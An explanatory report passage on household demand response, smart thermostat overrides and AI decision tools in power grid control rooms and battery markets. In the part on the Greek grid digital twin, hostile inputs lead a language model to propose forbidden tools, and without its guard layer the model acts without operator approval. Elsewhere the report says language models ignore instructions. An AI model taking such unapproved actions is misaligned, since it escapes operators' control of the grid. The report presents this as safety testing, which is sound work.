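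Households don't override independently, because the same heat makes all of them uncomfortable. Suppose 10,000 enrolled homes can each cut 1 kW, and 5% override on a mild evening but 30% on the hottest one. The total cut falls from 9.5 MW on the mild evening to 7 MW on the hottest, when the grid needs it most. To guarantee 10 MW on the hottest evening, the company would have to enrol about 14,300 homes. An average override rate from an ordinary summer would therefore be a poor guide to an emergency.

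### How long can hot water wait?

People are unlikely to override a device if they don't notice what it is doing. A hot-water tank is a good example because it can store heat for hours. Warming one litre of water by 1 °C takes about 1.16 watt-hours, so for a 200-litre tank heated by 40 °C:

stored energy = 200 × 40 × 1.16 watt-hours ≈ 9.3 kWh

Heating a 200-litre tank from 15 °C to 55 °C takes about 9.3 kWh, which a 3 kW element supplies in about 3.1 hours. An eight-minute shower at 40 °C, using eight litres a minute, takes 1.86 kWh, so a fully heated tank is enough for five showers. This assumes the hot water stays above the incoming cold water, as it largely does in a good upright tank. If the two mixed completely, the tank would drop below 40 °C during the second shower.

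The controller can put off heating until

latest start = time of next use − (energy needed − energy stored) ÷ heater power

Suppose the household has taken four showers by 10 p.m. and will take four more at 7 a.m. The tank still holds 1.9 kWh of heat and needs 7.4 kWh by morning. Adding the missing 5.6 kWh takes about 1.9 hours, and replacing the 0.5 kWh lost overnight takes another ten minutes. The element has to start by about 5 a.m., so the controller can wait seven hours without anyone noticing.

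If two people come home at 11 p.m. and want showers, the second shower will be cold. An override button would help little, because the element needs 37 minutes to heat enough water for one shower. It would be better for the household to set the controller in advance to always keep enough hot water for two showers. That reserve takes 3.7 kWh, leaving the controller 5.6 kWh to shift instead of 9.3 kWh. Across 10,000 tanks, the grid would lose 37 of 93 megawatt-hours of flexible storage. The controller also has to heat the tank enough from time to time to kill legionella bacteria, and neither a household preference nor a grid command should be able to cancel that.

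The same formula works for an electric car. A car that needs 14 kWh from a 7 kW charger by 7 a.m. can wait until 5 a.m. to start charging, and its owner has a reason to override only if she has to leave early. The owner of a home battery may not notice that it is empty until the power goes out. An override button gives her little protection against that, so the charge she keeps in reserve matters more.

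### What people delegated in the tariff trials

Software has adjustable autonomy if its user can change how much it decides. Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2015), in *Tariff Agent*, gave such software to ten people in the UK for 14 days. Each day, participants could choose one of four electricity tariffs for the next day. One had a fixed price of 15 pence per kWh. The other three charged a low price for consumption covered by wind power and a high price for the rest. The two prices were 3 and 23 pence on the riskiest of these tariffs, and 10 and 16 pence on the safest.

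The best tariff depended on how much of a home's consumption the wind would cover. The riskiest tariff was cheapest if wind covered more than half, and the fixed price was cheapest if it covered less than a sixth. The software estimated that share from a wind forecast and the home's consumption on the previous day. The researchers scaled the wind data so that the estimate would sometimes be wrong.

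Participants could choose among three settings. On the lowest, the software sent a text message suggesting a new tariff and switched only if the person replied "Yes". On the middle setting, it switched by itself and sent a text to confirm (level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). On the highest, it switched without a message, so participants would have had to look up what it had done (level 8). Everyone started on the lowest setting, five of the ten participants moved to the middle one for at least part of the trial, and nobody chose the highest.

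The five participants who let the software choose their tariff still did some of the forecasting. Together they corrected the software's estimate of their next day's consumption 26 times. One woman lowered hers before a weekend away and raised it for Saturdays, when she did her laundry. She said the confirmation texts reminded her to check whether her consumption would be different. Another participant found forecasting hard because her flatmates might run several loads of washing without warning. Asking households for a forecast is useful because people often know about plans for the next day that aren't in the software's data.

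Participants also checked the results, opening the website every 2.2 days on average. About 43% of page views were of the history page, where they could compare forecasts with what had happened. Most followed their spending through a daily text. The software sent 15 suggestions to people on the lowest setting, who accepted about two-thirds of them. Three people stayed on the fixed price throughout, mainly to avoid risk, though some knew they might save money by switching.

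Alan and colleagues recruited participants, half of whom belonged to a university, through personal contacts. The trial didn't affect participants' real bills. Instead, each person had a £30 budget and received what was left as a shopping voucher, worth £16.55 on average. The two-week trial was also too short to show whether people keep checking. Some participants said they would prefer less frequent messages in the long run, and an earlier study of a commercial learning thermostat found that users interacted with it less over time.

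In a six-week follow-up with 12 users, people took responsibility for the software's bad outcomes when they could adjust its autonomy. This may mean they felt in control, as the designers wanted. It could also suit a company that wants customers to blame themselves for its forecasting errors. A household can fairly take responsibility for the setting it chooses, but not for errors in a wind forecast it can't check.

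### Thermostats that learn from their users

People tolerate losing a few pence more easily than a cold house, so Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, let software control the real heating in 30 UK homes for four weeks in February and March 2015. The price changed every half hour, between 5 and 35 pence. Each household had a £100 budget and kept what it didn't spend, so it had to weigh warmth against money.

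The researchers gave each of three thermostat designs to ten homes. On the manual one, people used four sliders to set the temperature they wanted at different prices. The other two learned these preferences from the changes people made, but differed from each other in how they responded when someone pressed the "+" button.

With direct learning, the software treated each press as evidence about the person's preferences and heated to the temperature it calculated from all the evidence so far. The person might have to press several times to raise the target by half a degree. With indirect learning, the software also updated its estimate, but it first gave the person the temperature they had asked for, then returned to automatic control after an hour. All three designs had a separate button that turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the software learned.

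That button matters because an override can mean two things. A person who turns up the heating may always want a warmer house at that price, or she may have a cold today. If the software learns from every override, a week-long cold could raise her heating bill for the rest of the winter. If it learns from none, she has to make the same correction every evening. The button lets her say which she means, if she understands the difference.

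According to Alan and colleagues, participants understood the thermostats differently and expected different things of them, but found various ways to respond to prices while staying comfortable. The trial can't establish which design saved the most energy, because the homes differed in insulation and other factors that affect heating. The participants may also have been unusually interested, because the researchers sent out about 3,000 invitations and took the first suitable households to reply.

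### Colorado's locked thermostats

In both trials, people could always take back control. But on 30 August 2022, about 22,000 customers of Xcel Energy, a utility in Colorado, could not control their smart thermostats for hours while outdoor temperatures were above 32 °C. They had joined a scheme that let the company adjust their thermostats at times of high demand. According to Denver7, a local television station, customers received $100 for enrolling and $25 each year after. They had been able to override the adjustments in earlier events, but this time the thermostats displayed a message about an energy emergency and stayed locked.

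Xcel told Denver7 that this was the first time in the scheme's six years that customers had been unable to override. It attributed the emergency to an unexpected outage at Pueblo, combined with hot weather and heavy air conditioning use. One man said the thermostat at his partner's home was locked at 78 or 79 °F, about 26 °C. Some customers complained on social media that their homes had reached 88 °F, or 31 °C. Those readings are unverified and don't show how hot most of the homes became.

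The company's defence was that customers had volunteered, accepted payment and agreed to give up some control. There are other arguments for a lock. If a grid runs short of power and voluntary cuts fall through, staff may have to disconnect whole neighbourhoods, and households cannot override a blackout. A lock also stops some customers from keeping the payment while leaving the discomfort to others, and it gives the control room a firm figure for the reduction in demand when it most needs one. For example, if each thermostat reduced demand by 1 kW, 22,000 thermostats would provide a 22 MW reduction, and overrides by 30% of households would remove 6.6 MW of it.

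The argument from consent is weaker than it looks. A customer who has overridden every event for years could reasonably believe that she will always be able to, whatever the terms say. She may have signed up before she had a baby or before her father moved in, and the other people in the house may never have agreed to anything. Xcel couldn't tell from a thermostat whether 31 °C was dangerous for someone in the room. An override is the simplest way for a household to tell the company.

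A lock that stops households from overriding could reduce how much demand the company can cut in later emergencies. Suppose 20% of households would override on the hottest day. If the lock drives more than 20% of all households out of the scheme, the company can cut less demand that day than if it had kept the override. It also loses those homes during milder events, when few of them would have overridden.

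A company could keep most of the certainty that locked thermostats provide without leaving anyone stuck in a hot house. It could offer a separate, better-paid contract for emergencies that plainly states the thermostat will be locked. The lock could release above an agreed indoor temperature, and households with a medical need could keep their override. Other households could override the lock by giving up that season's payment, which would discourage casual use but let anyone in trouble cool their home at once. Australia's emergency backstop for rooftop solar also removes the owner's choice, but it doesn't make the house hotter.

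### Prosumers' motives in a control equation

The company executives whom Bakr (2018) interviewed for *Dynamic Demand Response in Residential Prosumer Collectives* expected automation to dominate the management of flexible demand. Engineers who design such automation need to estimate how much control people will give it. *Distributed control of DC grids* (Cucuzzella, Bouman and colleagues, 2019) estimates this from a survey and builds the estimate into a controller for a small grid of prosumers who share power.

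They received 794 valid responses from people in the Netherlands, who rated their willingness to let automation control six household devices. The survey also measured two groups of values. Self-transcendence values concern nature and other people, while self-enhancement values concern wealth, status, pleasure and comfort. For each device, the model predicts

willingness = average willingness + a × self-transcendence + b × self-enhancement

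Both value scores are in standard deviations from the average. For a thermostat, the average willingness is 0.624, a is 0.071 and b is 0.039. In a community two standard deviations above average on self-transcendence and one below on self-enhancement, willingness is 0.624 + 0.142 − 0.039, or about 0.73.

Cucuzzella and colleagues then averaged the six devices, weighted by their energy use, and multiplied the result by the half of household consumption that they estimated automation could control. For an average community, this gives 0.62 × 0.5, so the controller may cut about 31% of demand. It divides the cut among prosumers by minimising a total cost. For prosumer *i*, the part of that cost that represents lost comfort is

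discomfort = (demand not met)² ÷ (2 × πᵢ)

A smaller πᵢ means that prosumer *i* wants more comfort. Because the shortfall is squared, a second lost kilowatt adds three times as much to the penalty as the first, so the controller tends to spread the cut over many homes. It gives larger cuts to homes with a larger πᵢ. It also has to keep voltages within limits, which can prevent it from making the full cut.

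The researchers tested the controller only in a simulation of ten prosumers. It cut demand by 44.1% when allowed to do everything technically possible, and by 30.3% when limited to what the average Dutch respondent would accept. The cut was 34.8% for a strongly environmental community and 30.6% for a strongly self-interested one. The differences between communities were much smaller than the gap between what was technically possible and what people would accept.

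The survey-based numbers are less reliable than the model's equations. The model converts a 3 on the survey's five-point scale into a 50% chance of adoption, but someone who chooses the midpoint may just be unsure. The two groups of values explained only about 10% of the variation in people's answers, and Cucuzzella and colleagues warn that stated intentions may not match what people do. The simulated prosumers had all adopted automation already and could not override it. An estimate of a community's average willingness can help a company decide how much flexibility to plan for, but it doesn't show that any particular household has consented.

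A follow-up by some of the same researchers leaves the adjustment to people. In *An Integrated Human-physical Framework for Control of Power Grids* (Feng, Cucuzzella and colleagues, 2020), the controller sets a financial incentive, and each prosumer responds by changing her own consumption. Once behaviour has settled,

share of normal demand used = personal norm − responsiveness × incentive

The personal norm is the share of her normal demand that she would use without payment, and it depends on her values. If it is 0.8, her responsiveness is 0.5 and the incentive is 0.4, she uses 60% of her normal demand. Paying her gives her more control than a direct cut does, but her demand doesn't fall until she acts. Feng and colleagues tested their model only in simulation, where people respond exactly as the equation predicts. Real households could ignore the payment or be asleep when it changes.

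### One manager for six buildings

*Human-on-the-loop Distributed Control of Grid-Interactive Buildings for Demand Response Participation* (Mazarei Saadabadi, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system in which one facility manager decides for a group of buildings, such as a university campus. When a utility asks the group to reduce its demand, she decides how much to accept, and software adjusts the air conditioning in her own building. The other buildings never receive her command, but her decision spreads because each building compares its comfort with its neighbours' and adjusts its cooling until they match.

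The buildings compare their positions within an allowed range of temperatures:

comfort index = (indoor temperature − lowest allowed temperature) ÷ (highest − lowest allowed temperature)

The index is 0.5 at a building's preferred temperature and 1 at its upper limit, so two buildings with the same index can be different amounts above their preferred temperatures. At an index of 0.86, a building with a range of 1 °C either side of its preferred temperature is 0.7 °C too warm, and one with a range of 3 °C either side is 2.2 °C too warm. Whoever sets the ranges therefore decides how the discomfort is divided.

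Mazarei Saadabadi and colleagues simulated a utility asking six buildings, with a combined load of 1,037 kW, to cut 250 kW from 4 to 8 p.m. The software converted this into a 38.9 kW cut for the manager's building, and the others followed. A separate program limited how far and how fast she could change her building's power, so that a sudden command wouldn't push the others outside their temperature ranges. When she accepted the full request, the combined load fell by 249 kW and the index never exceeded 0.86.

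In another run, the manager reduced her commitment to 200 kW at 4:30 p.m., when the cut was 254 kW. The cut fell to 191 kW by 5:09 but did not stay within 5 kW of the new target until 5:41, more than an hour after her decision. When she made the same change at 6 p.m., after the buildings had settled, the cut came within 5 kW of the target in 16 minutes. A utility relying on this group would have to allow for such delays, even if the manager told it of the change immediately.

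These results come from a simulation with exact sensors and a constant outdoor temperature of 30 °C. The researchers also chose buildings that warm up and cool down quickly enough to respond during an event. If the air conditioning in the manager's building stopped, the temperature would rise from 25 °C to its 27 °C limit in about half an hour, while the hot-water tank could wait seven hours. The mathematical guarantees don't cover noisy measurements, which any real building would have.

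The manager's changes of mind were scripted, so the simulation provides no evidence about how well a person would judge the trade-off. She can correct the automation, but the people in the other five buildings cannot override it. If someone finds a classroom too hot, they have to reach the manager, who has to change the target for all six buildings or find another way to cool that room.

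## What do AI systems decide in control rooms and markets now?

The newest AI systems in control rooms mostly read data and make recommendations. Many of them are built on language models like the one behind ChatGPT. The software that acts without human approval is usually older and handles a narrower range of tasks.

| Authority | What people still do | Examples | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
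| Reads data | Interpret the answer, decide and act | aLLarMa and eGridGPT, American assistants for control-room alarms | In development |
| Recommends | Choose, change or reject an option, then act | GridOptions, for overloaded lines at TenneT; Genie, for maintenance requests in California; AINETUS, a European research assistant | GridOptions in use; Genie in use, according to its vendor; AINETUS released as open source |
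| Acts after approval | Approve a plan or a single action | Language-model agents that run grid calculations, in France and on a model of the Greek grid | Research tests |
| Acts alone | Set limits beforehand, watch, and stop it if necessary | AGC, market dispatch, battery bidding, automatic curtailment of wind farms | Routine |

A program's place in the table depends little on how sophisticated it is. AGC does a short calculation every few seconds and commands power stations directly, while a language model that can explain a thousand alarms may not be able to change anything.

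### Assistants that read alarms

After a major disturbance, an operator has to work out which few of the thousands of alarms matter. EPRI (2026) describes aLLarMa, an application that lets staff ask about alarms and operating data in ordinary language and uses a language model to explain the results. Another tool, eGridGPT, comes from the US national laboratory formerly called NREL. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents it as an alarm dashboard whose AI model runs on site, because utilities that follow NERC's security rules avoid the cloud.

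Choi lists several obstacles, including confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of training and extreme events that may be unlike anything in the model's training data. He also asks how NERC's certification, which human operators need, would apply to AI. His slides describe what the laboratory is building but give no test results, so they don't show how often the model reads alarms correctly.

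An AI assistant that can only read grid data can still affect an operator's decisions. Suppose a failed transformer sets off 40 alarms and a faulty relay elsewhere sets off one. If the assistant summarizes all 41 as a transformer failure, the operator may never check the relay, even though she still has full authority to act.

### Several answers to one overload

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Its GridOptions tool forecasts line overloads up to 24 hours ahead and recommends ways to prevent them, mainly by changing how lines connect inside substations so that power takes a different route. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision tools in a transmission operator's control room. Koster and Viebahn work at TenneT.

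GridOptions uses quality-diversity optimisation to look for several good answers that differ from one another, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns only the best one. For example, one option might remove an overload completely but need six switching operations, while another needs only two but leaves the line 2% over its limit. The tool shows evidence for and against each option, and the operator decides whether the extra relief justifies the extra switching. Koster and colleagues argue that this uses the operator's expertise and discourages her from relying on the tool too much or too little.

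Information flows only from the tool to the operator, however. If a crew is working at one of the substations, the operator can reject the options that involve it, but she can't tell the tool to exclude that substation and search again. The successor that Koster and colleagues propose would let her do this. They listened to operators think aloud in two sessions in TenneT's control room and found that decisions depended heavily on how much time was left and how uncertain the forecast was. Staff planning a day ahead have plenty of time but can't be sure where the congestion will be, whereas after a line fails they know exactly where it is but have almost no time. Koster and colleagues therefore designed a different way for the operator and the tool to work together in each situation.

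### The minutes after a line fails

In the real-time pattern, the software first detects that a line or other element has failed and that the grid has seriously breached its safety limits. It alerts the operator and indicates how urgent the problem is. She identifies what has happened and decides that she must act immediately.

She then looks at remedies the software has already calculated. These come from N−1 analysis, which tests whether a grid of N elements could survive losing any one of them. Now that one element has failed, the next failure would be the second, so she needs an N−2 analysis with the latest data. She limits the search, for example to one region and five minutes. The software shows her the results with their trade-offs. She judges whether they would work and chooses one that would still hold after another failure. If there is time, she can change the limits and search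 again.

This pattern gives people a role at timescales of seconds to minutes, which Lew and colleagues' speed rule leaves out. It would suit the overloaded line into the town but would have been too slow for the voltage rise in Spain.

The operator's most important decision may be the limits she sets on the search. If she restricts it to the north of the grid and the best remedy is at a substation just outside that area, the software won't show it to her. A wider search might find it, but might also take too long. She has to choose when she has the least time to think, so experience in setting limits could matter as much as skill in comparing results.

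### Planning hours or a day ahead

In the intraday pattern, the operator builds a plan one action at a time. She might notice that most of the effective remedies change the same substation in the same way. She keeps that change and asks the software to find the best second one. If some congestion remains, she keeps both and asks for a third. She can then take these actions one after another as the forecast becomes clearer. For example, she might reconfigure the first substation at 3 p.m. and the second only if the flow is still rising at 4 p.m. The software keeps recalculating and alerts her if conditions go beyond what the plan can handle.

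When planning a day ahead, the operator starts with several weather forecasts that put congestion in different places. She picks two that disagree and asks for remedies for each. She then has the software test the remedies for the windy forecast against the calm one, and vice versa, to find a plan that works for both. In Koster and colleagues' example, she finds such a plan but decides not to carry it out yet, because there is still time to see how the weather develops.

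To support all three patterns, they sketch a screen with a timeline from the present to 48 hours ahead, the operator's saved strategies, and a record of the searches she has requested. She needs the record because repeated searches could quickly produce more results than she can track. The patterns are designs based on what a few operators at one company said, and TenneT's staff don't yet work this way.

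AI4REALNET, the project behind this work, has also released an open-source assistant called AINETUS. Bessa's *AINETUS* describes learning agents that suggest actions, a neural network that estimates power flows, and an interface where operators can adopt those suggestions. One component predicts when an agent is about to fail, which could give the operator time to take over. By February 2026 the team had tested the parts within the project and planned to integrate them at RTE, the French transmission operator, in April. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the software is now available worldwide and that one of its two grid applications alerts the operator when gaps in the data rule out full autonomy. Grid companies can therefore download and experiment with AINETUS, but its release doesn't show that any control room relies on it.

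### Maintenance requests in California

The most ambitious claims for a working system come from California. The state's system operator, CAISO, is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, so it oversees the security of neighbouring grids as well as its own. A company that wants to take a line or power station out of service for maintenance must send CAISO a request, and staff check that the details are right and that the grid can manage without the equipment. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of CAISO compare this to airport security, where staff have to check every entry because one error can have serious consequences.

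Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports more than 500 new outage requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission equipment, with about 3,000 outages under way at any time. Reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the Genie system that helps with this work.

Genie divides the job among several agents. One writes a nightly report on the next day's outages and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the documents it used. A third monitors critical outages and raises an alert if conditions change. Some agents start automatically in response to events. Khuhro calls these autonomous, but their job is to analyse, monitor and advise. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, one agent looks for important words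 in the free-text notes that companies attach to requests, and another compares each request with similar past requests.

According to Khuhro, Genie is in production and analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, or about one second each. Reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision. He attributes these results to a presentation by CAISO's Gopinathan at an engineering conference, but the company that sells the product made them public.

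CAISO's own publications are more cautious. In the second half of 2025, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan called Genie a prototype, said that its suggestions "will remain advisory", and gave no figures for speed. Latitude Media reported that in July 2025 CAISO was still testing four agents one at a time and working out how long a review took without AI. In December, chief executive Mainzer (2025) still called the project a pilot in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*. CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026) says that staff were "testing a new AI tool" to monitor the next day's generating capacity across the region. It doesn't name the tool, but Khuhro describes a similar display as live. These accounts are consistent with a pilot that went into production in 2026, but they don't independently confirm the eight-minute figure.

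Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure time saved. Forty hours spread over 700 requests is about three and a half minutes each. The company saves time only if reviewers spend less than that on some requests after reading Genie's report. For example, if they spend three and a half minutes on each of the 100 requests that Genie flags and 30 seconds on each of the other 600, the total falls to about 11 hours. Most of that saving comes from looking less closely at the requests Genie doesn't flag.

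So although Genie only makes recommendations, it can influence which requests get a thorough review. Khuhro doesn't report how many real problems it fails to flag, which is the important figure. When the conference audience asked how to test for such misses, the panel recommended comparing AI results with older methods and keeping people as a second check. People are less likely to catch misses if they have cut back their own checks because the software seems reliable.

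CAISO has kept a separate human check for the riskiest maintenance. Under a new procedure in its summer 2026 presentation, a company has to ask the reliability coordinator's operator for verbal approval in the 30 minutes before it begins a critical planned outage. By then the operator can see the weather, the flows and any equipment that failed overnight, which the reviewers did not know for certain the day before.

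### Language models that run the calculations

Language models make mistakes with numbers, so several teams have the model choose which calculation to run and leave the arithmetic to a power-flow solver, a program that calculates the flow on every line and the voltage at every point of a grid.

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have designed agents that follow an operator's usual steps, according to Khuhro's report of the same conference. The agents check for overloads and voltage problems, look for a remedy, and rerun the analysis to test it. The laboratory also found that language models make up types of data and sometimes ignore instructions. Out-of-date measurements are another danger. If a line went out of service ten minutes ago and the data still shows it in service, a solver will give a precise answer for the wrong grid configuration.

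RTE has built an interface that gives agents 34 tools for loading a grid model, changing it and analysing the result. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how an engineer would use it. She asks what would happen if a certain line failed, a planning agent breaks the question into steps, and she approves the plan before other agents carry it out. In early tests, an agent completed an N−1 analysis on standard test networks and on networks as large as RTE's own. Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often it succeeds.

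A full analysis can produce more results than a language model can process, so RTE's interface filters or aggregates some of them first. The engineer can still request the details, but if the filter removes a line at 99% of its limit because it isn't overloaded, she has to know that such lines exist before she can ask about them. RTE also wants the available tools to depend on the user's job, so that someone in grid operations, for instance, doesn't have the tools planners use to change the network's structure.

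The fullest test results come from a model of the Greek transmission grid. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, placed a layer of ordinary software between the language model and its tools. The layer rejects any tool that isn't on an approved list and stops the language model after a set number of steps. It takes the numbers in each answer from the solver's results or the measurements, so the language model can't generate its own. If the language model proposes an action that would change the system's state or send a notification, the layer holds it until the operator gives a single-use approval for that exact action.

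The researchers ran each of 118 tasks five times, for 590 runs. The model chose the right tool in 96.5% of the runs scored for tool choice, and 93.7% of all runs succeeded. No run broke the layer's rules, although hostile inputs led the model to propose a forbidden tool 15 times. The rules were also never broken in tests with three other language models. When the researchers removed the layer, the same model carried out actions without approval. The checks took less than 0.02 seconds.

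Test software stood in for the operator and approved the model's proposals, so the study provides no evidence about how well a person would judge them. In 3 of 60 ordinary approval runs, the model proposed an action on one line when the task required two. The layer correctly held these proposals but could not detect that they were incomplete, so an operator would have had to notice the missing line. The test grid was also small, with 35 connection points and 46 lines.

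If a grid company let a general-purpose model operate real switches, it couldn't rely on instructions alone to keep the model within bounds. It would need barriers the model can't bypass, like the layer in the Greek tests.

### Who approves a battery's bids?

Grid companies have long let software act on its own, usually within a narrow job. On the Orkney islands in Scotland, the local network company has used an automatic system since 2009 to reduce the output of wind farms when the cables are full. Nobody approves each reduction, but engineers decided in advance which farms would cut back first. France has automatically coordinated the voltage settings of large power stations for decades. Staff can predict what these controllers will do. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that AI agents differ from traditional automation because they can put together new sequences of actions and change tactics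 as they go.

Battery bidding software has a narrow job, but it continually revises its plans as forecasts change. In Australia's main electricity market, the owner of a large battery submits quantities of power at a range of prices, for both charging and discharging. Every five minutes, a dispatch program run by AEMO, the market operator, combines all the bids and sends each battery a target. The owner can't change the prices during the day but can keep moving quantities between them. Tesla sells a program called Autobidder that submits and revises these bids, and it was used early on at the Hornsdale battery in South Australia.

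Suppose a 100 MW battery holds 200 megawatt-hours, enough for two hours at full power. At 5 p.m. electricity costs $120 per megawatt-hour, and the forecast for 7 to 9 p.m. is $300. Ignoring losses, selling everything now would earn $24,000 and waiting would earn $60,000, so the software offers the power only at prices above $250. At 5:30 a new forecast puts the evening price at $100 because the wind is picking up. The software lowers its offer to $110, and the dispatch program starts discharging the battery within minutes.

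A person has time to approve each bid, since it doesn't have to be made within a fraction of a second, but there are many bids to check. A day has 288 five-minute intervals, so a trader who took one minute to check each bid would spend nearly five hours a day on a single battery. The same battery may also be selling frequency services in ten other markets. In practice, people set limits on the software, such as how much charge it must hold back and how often it may cycle the battery, then watch the results and intervene if something looks wrong.

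Market rules affect how much people can check. In California, bids for the real-time market close 75 minutes before each hour, even though dispatch runs every five minutes, so a trader could review 24 sets of bids a day. Closing bids earlier makes human approval easier, but it prevents battery owners from using the latest forecast, which could leave batteries empty when the grid needs them.

These batteries are now a large part of the grid. Mainzer says California added 4,260 MW of storage in 2025 by the start of December, about as much power as four large nuclear reactors. That figure covers all new batteries, whether people or software write their bids.

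If 1,000 MW of batteries use the same bidding program, a new forecast could lead it to bid to switch them all from charging to discharging, a swing of 2,000 MW. But the dispatch program receives the bids before the batteries move, accepts only as much power as the grid needs, and spreads the change over five minutes. Home batteries that only react to a price don't go through this check. Bidding makes large batteries safer in this respect, even though no person approves the bids.

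The dispatch program won't correct every mistake. In Australia it settles one five-minute interval at a time, so it will accept a bid to sell all of a battery's charge at 5 p.m. even if the grid will be short of power at 7 p.m. The owner's software decides when to use the stored energy, and it is designed to make money. If the forecast is right, it will usually save enough charge for the evening, when prices are high.

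The battery owner's staff can take over the bidding, declare the battery unavailable or disconnect it. AEMO can limit its output or direct it to charge or discharge if the grid's security is at risk. Switching off the bidding software doesn't stop the battery, because the last valid bid stays in force until someone replaces it. If the program crashes at 4 p.m. after offering power at $110, the battery may keep selling at that price through the evening. Staff therefore need a safe bid ready to submit by hand.

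### How the 2022 forecast compares

In 2022, Lew and colleagues expected autonomous agents to trade power for utilities, individuals and intermediaries. Software was already doing this for companies with large batteries. This software is specialised, so it can decide when to sell a battery's charge but can't answer questions about alarms or review a maintenance request.

Most households have more limited access to the market, benefiting from it without submitting their own bids. An aggregator may trade the combined output of their batteries, or a retailer may pass on the wholesale price and offer software that responds to it. Amber Electric, an Australian retailer, passes on the wholesale price, and its software tries to charge a customer's battery when power is cheap and discharge it when power is expensive. The customer can turn the automation off. In these arrangements, the company usually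 chooses the software.

Lew and colleagues' speed rule has only partly held up. The new tools have appeared in the slower jobs, which they wanted people and machines to share. GridOptions looks hours ahead, and Genie reviews the next day's maintenance. Relays, governors and droop settings still handle most of the fast jobs, generally without AI. Grid companies have started with jobs where a person has time to check the answer, so a mistake can do little immediate harm if somebody catches it.

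## How well do people supervise grid automation?

A tool that only gives advice is safe if the person using it notices when the advice is bad. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes bad advice harder to notice. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where operators had begun to watch computers do work they used to do by hand.

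Bainbridge observed that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it can't handle a problem, so she gets the rarest and hardest cases and little practice. Suppose a line overloads 50 times a year and an operator works out the remedy each time. If software takes over the 48 easiest cases, she practises only twice a year, on the two cases the software couldn't solve. Staff who learned the job by hand may manage for years on their old skills, but their replacements won't have those skills.

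Taking over from automation is also harder than staying in control. Someone who runs a plant by hand knows what it has been doing and what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge noted that some operators came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. When automation fails, the operator has to gain that understanding during the emergency. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

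Constant watching is a poor way to supervise automation. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working. Her suggestions included regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they rarely see it fail.

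CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, warned in December 2024 that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI decisions affect grid operations.

### The habit of pressing "OK"

A skilled operator can still accept a bad recommendation without checking it properly. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of mistake. The operator may do something wrong because the software recommended it, or fail to act because the software gave no warning. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both in a simulated flying task. People with a mostly reliable automated aid missed events it didn't flag, and some followed its wrong instructions even though accurate instruments contradicted them.

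NERC warns that pressing "OK" can become a habit in a control room too. If software is right 99 times out of 100, an operator who checks everything will usually find nothing wrong. When she skips a check, usually nothing bad happens, so she skips more of them.

A person who has stopped checking recommendations leaves the same record as one who checks them carefully and agrees, because both approve them. A company can't use its approval rate to distinguish the two unless it knows how many of the recommendations were bad.

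### August 2003: alarms that stopped without warning

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. In its official report of April 2004, a joint US–Canadian task force traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio and the control room of a utility called FirstEnergy.

Shortly after 2:14 p.m., FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working without an alert. The operators relied on it to report changes, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Their other screens still worked, although server failures later slowed them down, and an operator who checked them could have found signs of trouble.

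Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines failed one after another when they touched trees that had grown too tall, though none was carrying more than its rated limit. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, but no alarm sounded.

The operators had other clues. At 2:32 p.m. a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy had no alarm to match the report. Other companies and a nuclear plant called later. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed. They restarted one at 3:08 p.m. and thought they had solved the problem, but didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working. The regional coordinator, which should have provided a second check, was also missing information. One of its analysts had switched off the automatic runs of a grid-monitoring program to fix a data error, then forgotten to switch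 them back on.

By about 3:45 p.m., the operators had begun to realise that their computer system was failing. The investigators concluded that, until another major line disconnected at 4:06 p.m., cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could still have prevented the wider blackout, but nobody ordered the cut.

Unlike the Spanish operators in 2025, FirstEnergy's staff had nearly two hours between the first failure and the uncontrollable cascade. They also had full authority to act, but they understood the situation too late to use it. A regular test alarm could have helped if a separate device had alerted them when the test alarm didn't arrive.

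### December 2005: a reservoir with a false water level

Taum Sauk was a pumped-hydro plant in Missouri, with an upper reservoir on top of a mountain. The utility AmerenUE ran it remotely. At night, pumps filled the reservoir and stopped when sensors indicated that the water had reached a set level. The reservoir had no spillway to carry away excess water.

The reservoir's water-level sensors sat inside pipes fixed to its inner wall. Investigators for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found that the pipes had come loose and bent, which lifted the sensors. With less water above them, the sensors gave readings several feet too low. Before dawn on 14 December 2005, the pumps kept running while water poured over the wall and washed away the embankment underneath. The reservoir collapsed and released at least a billion gallons, or nearly four million cubic metres. The flood destroyed the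 home of a state park superintendent, whose family of five survived.

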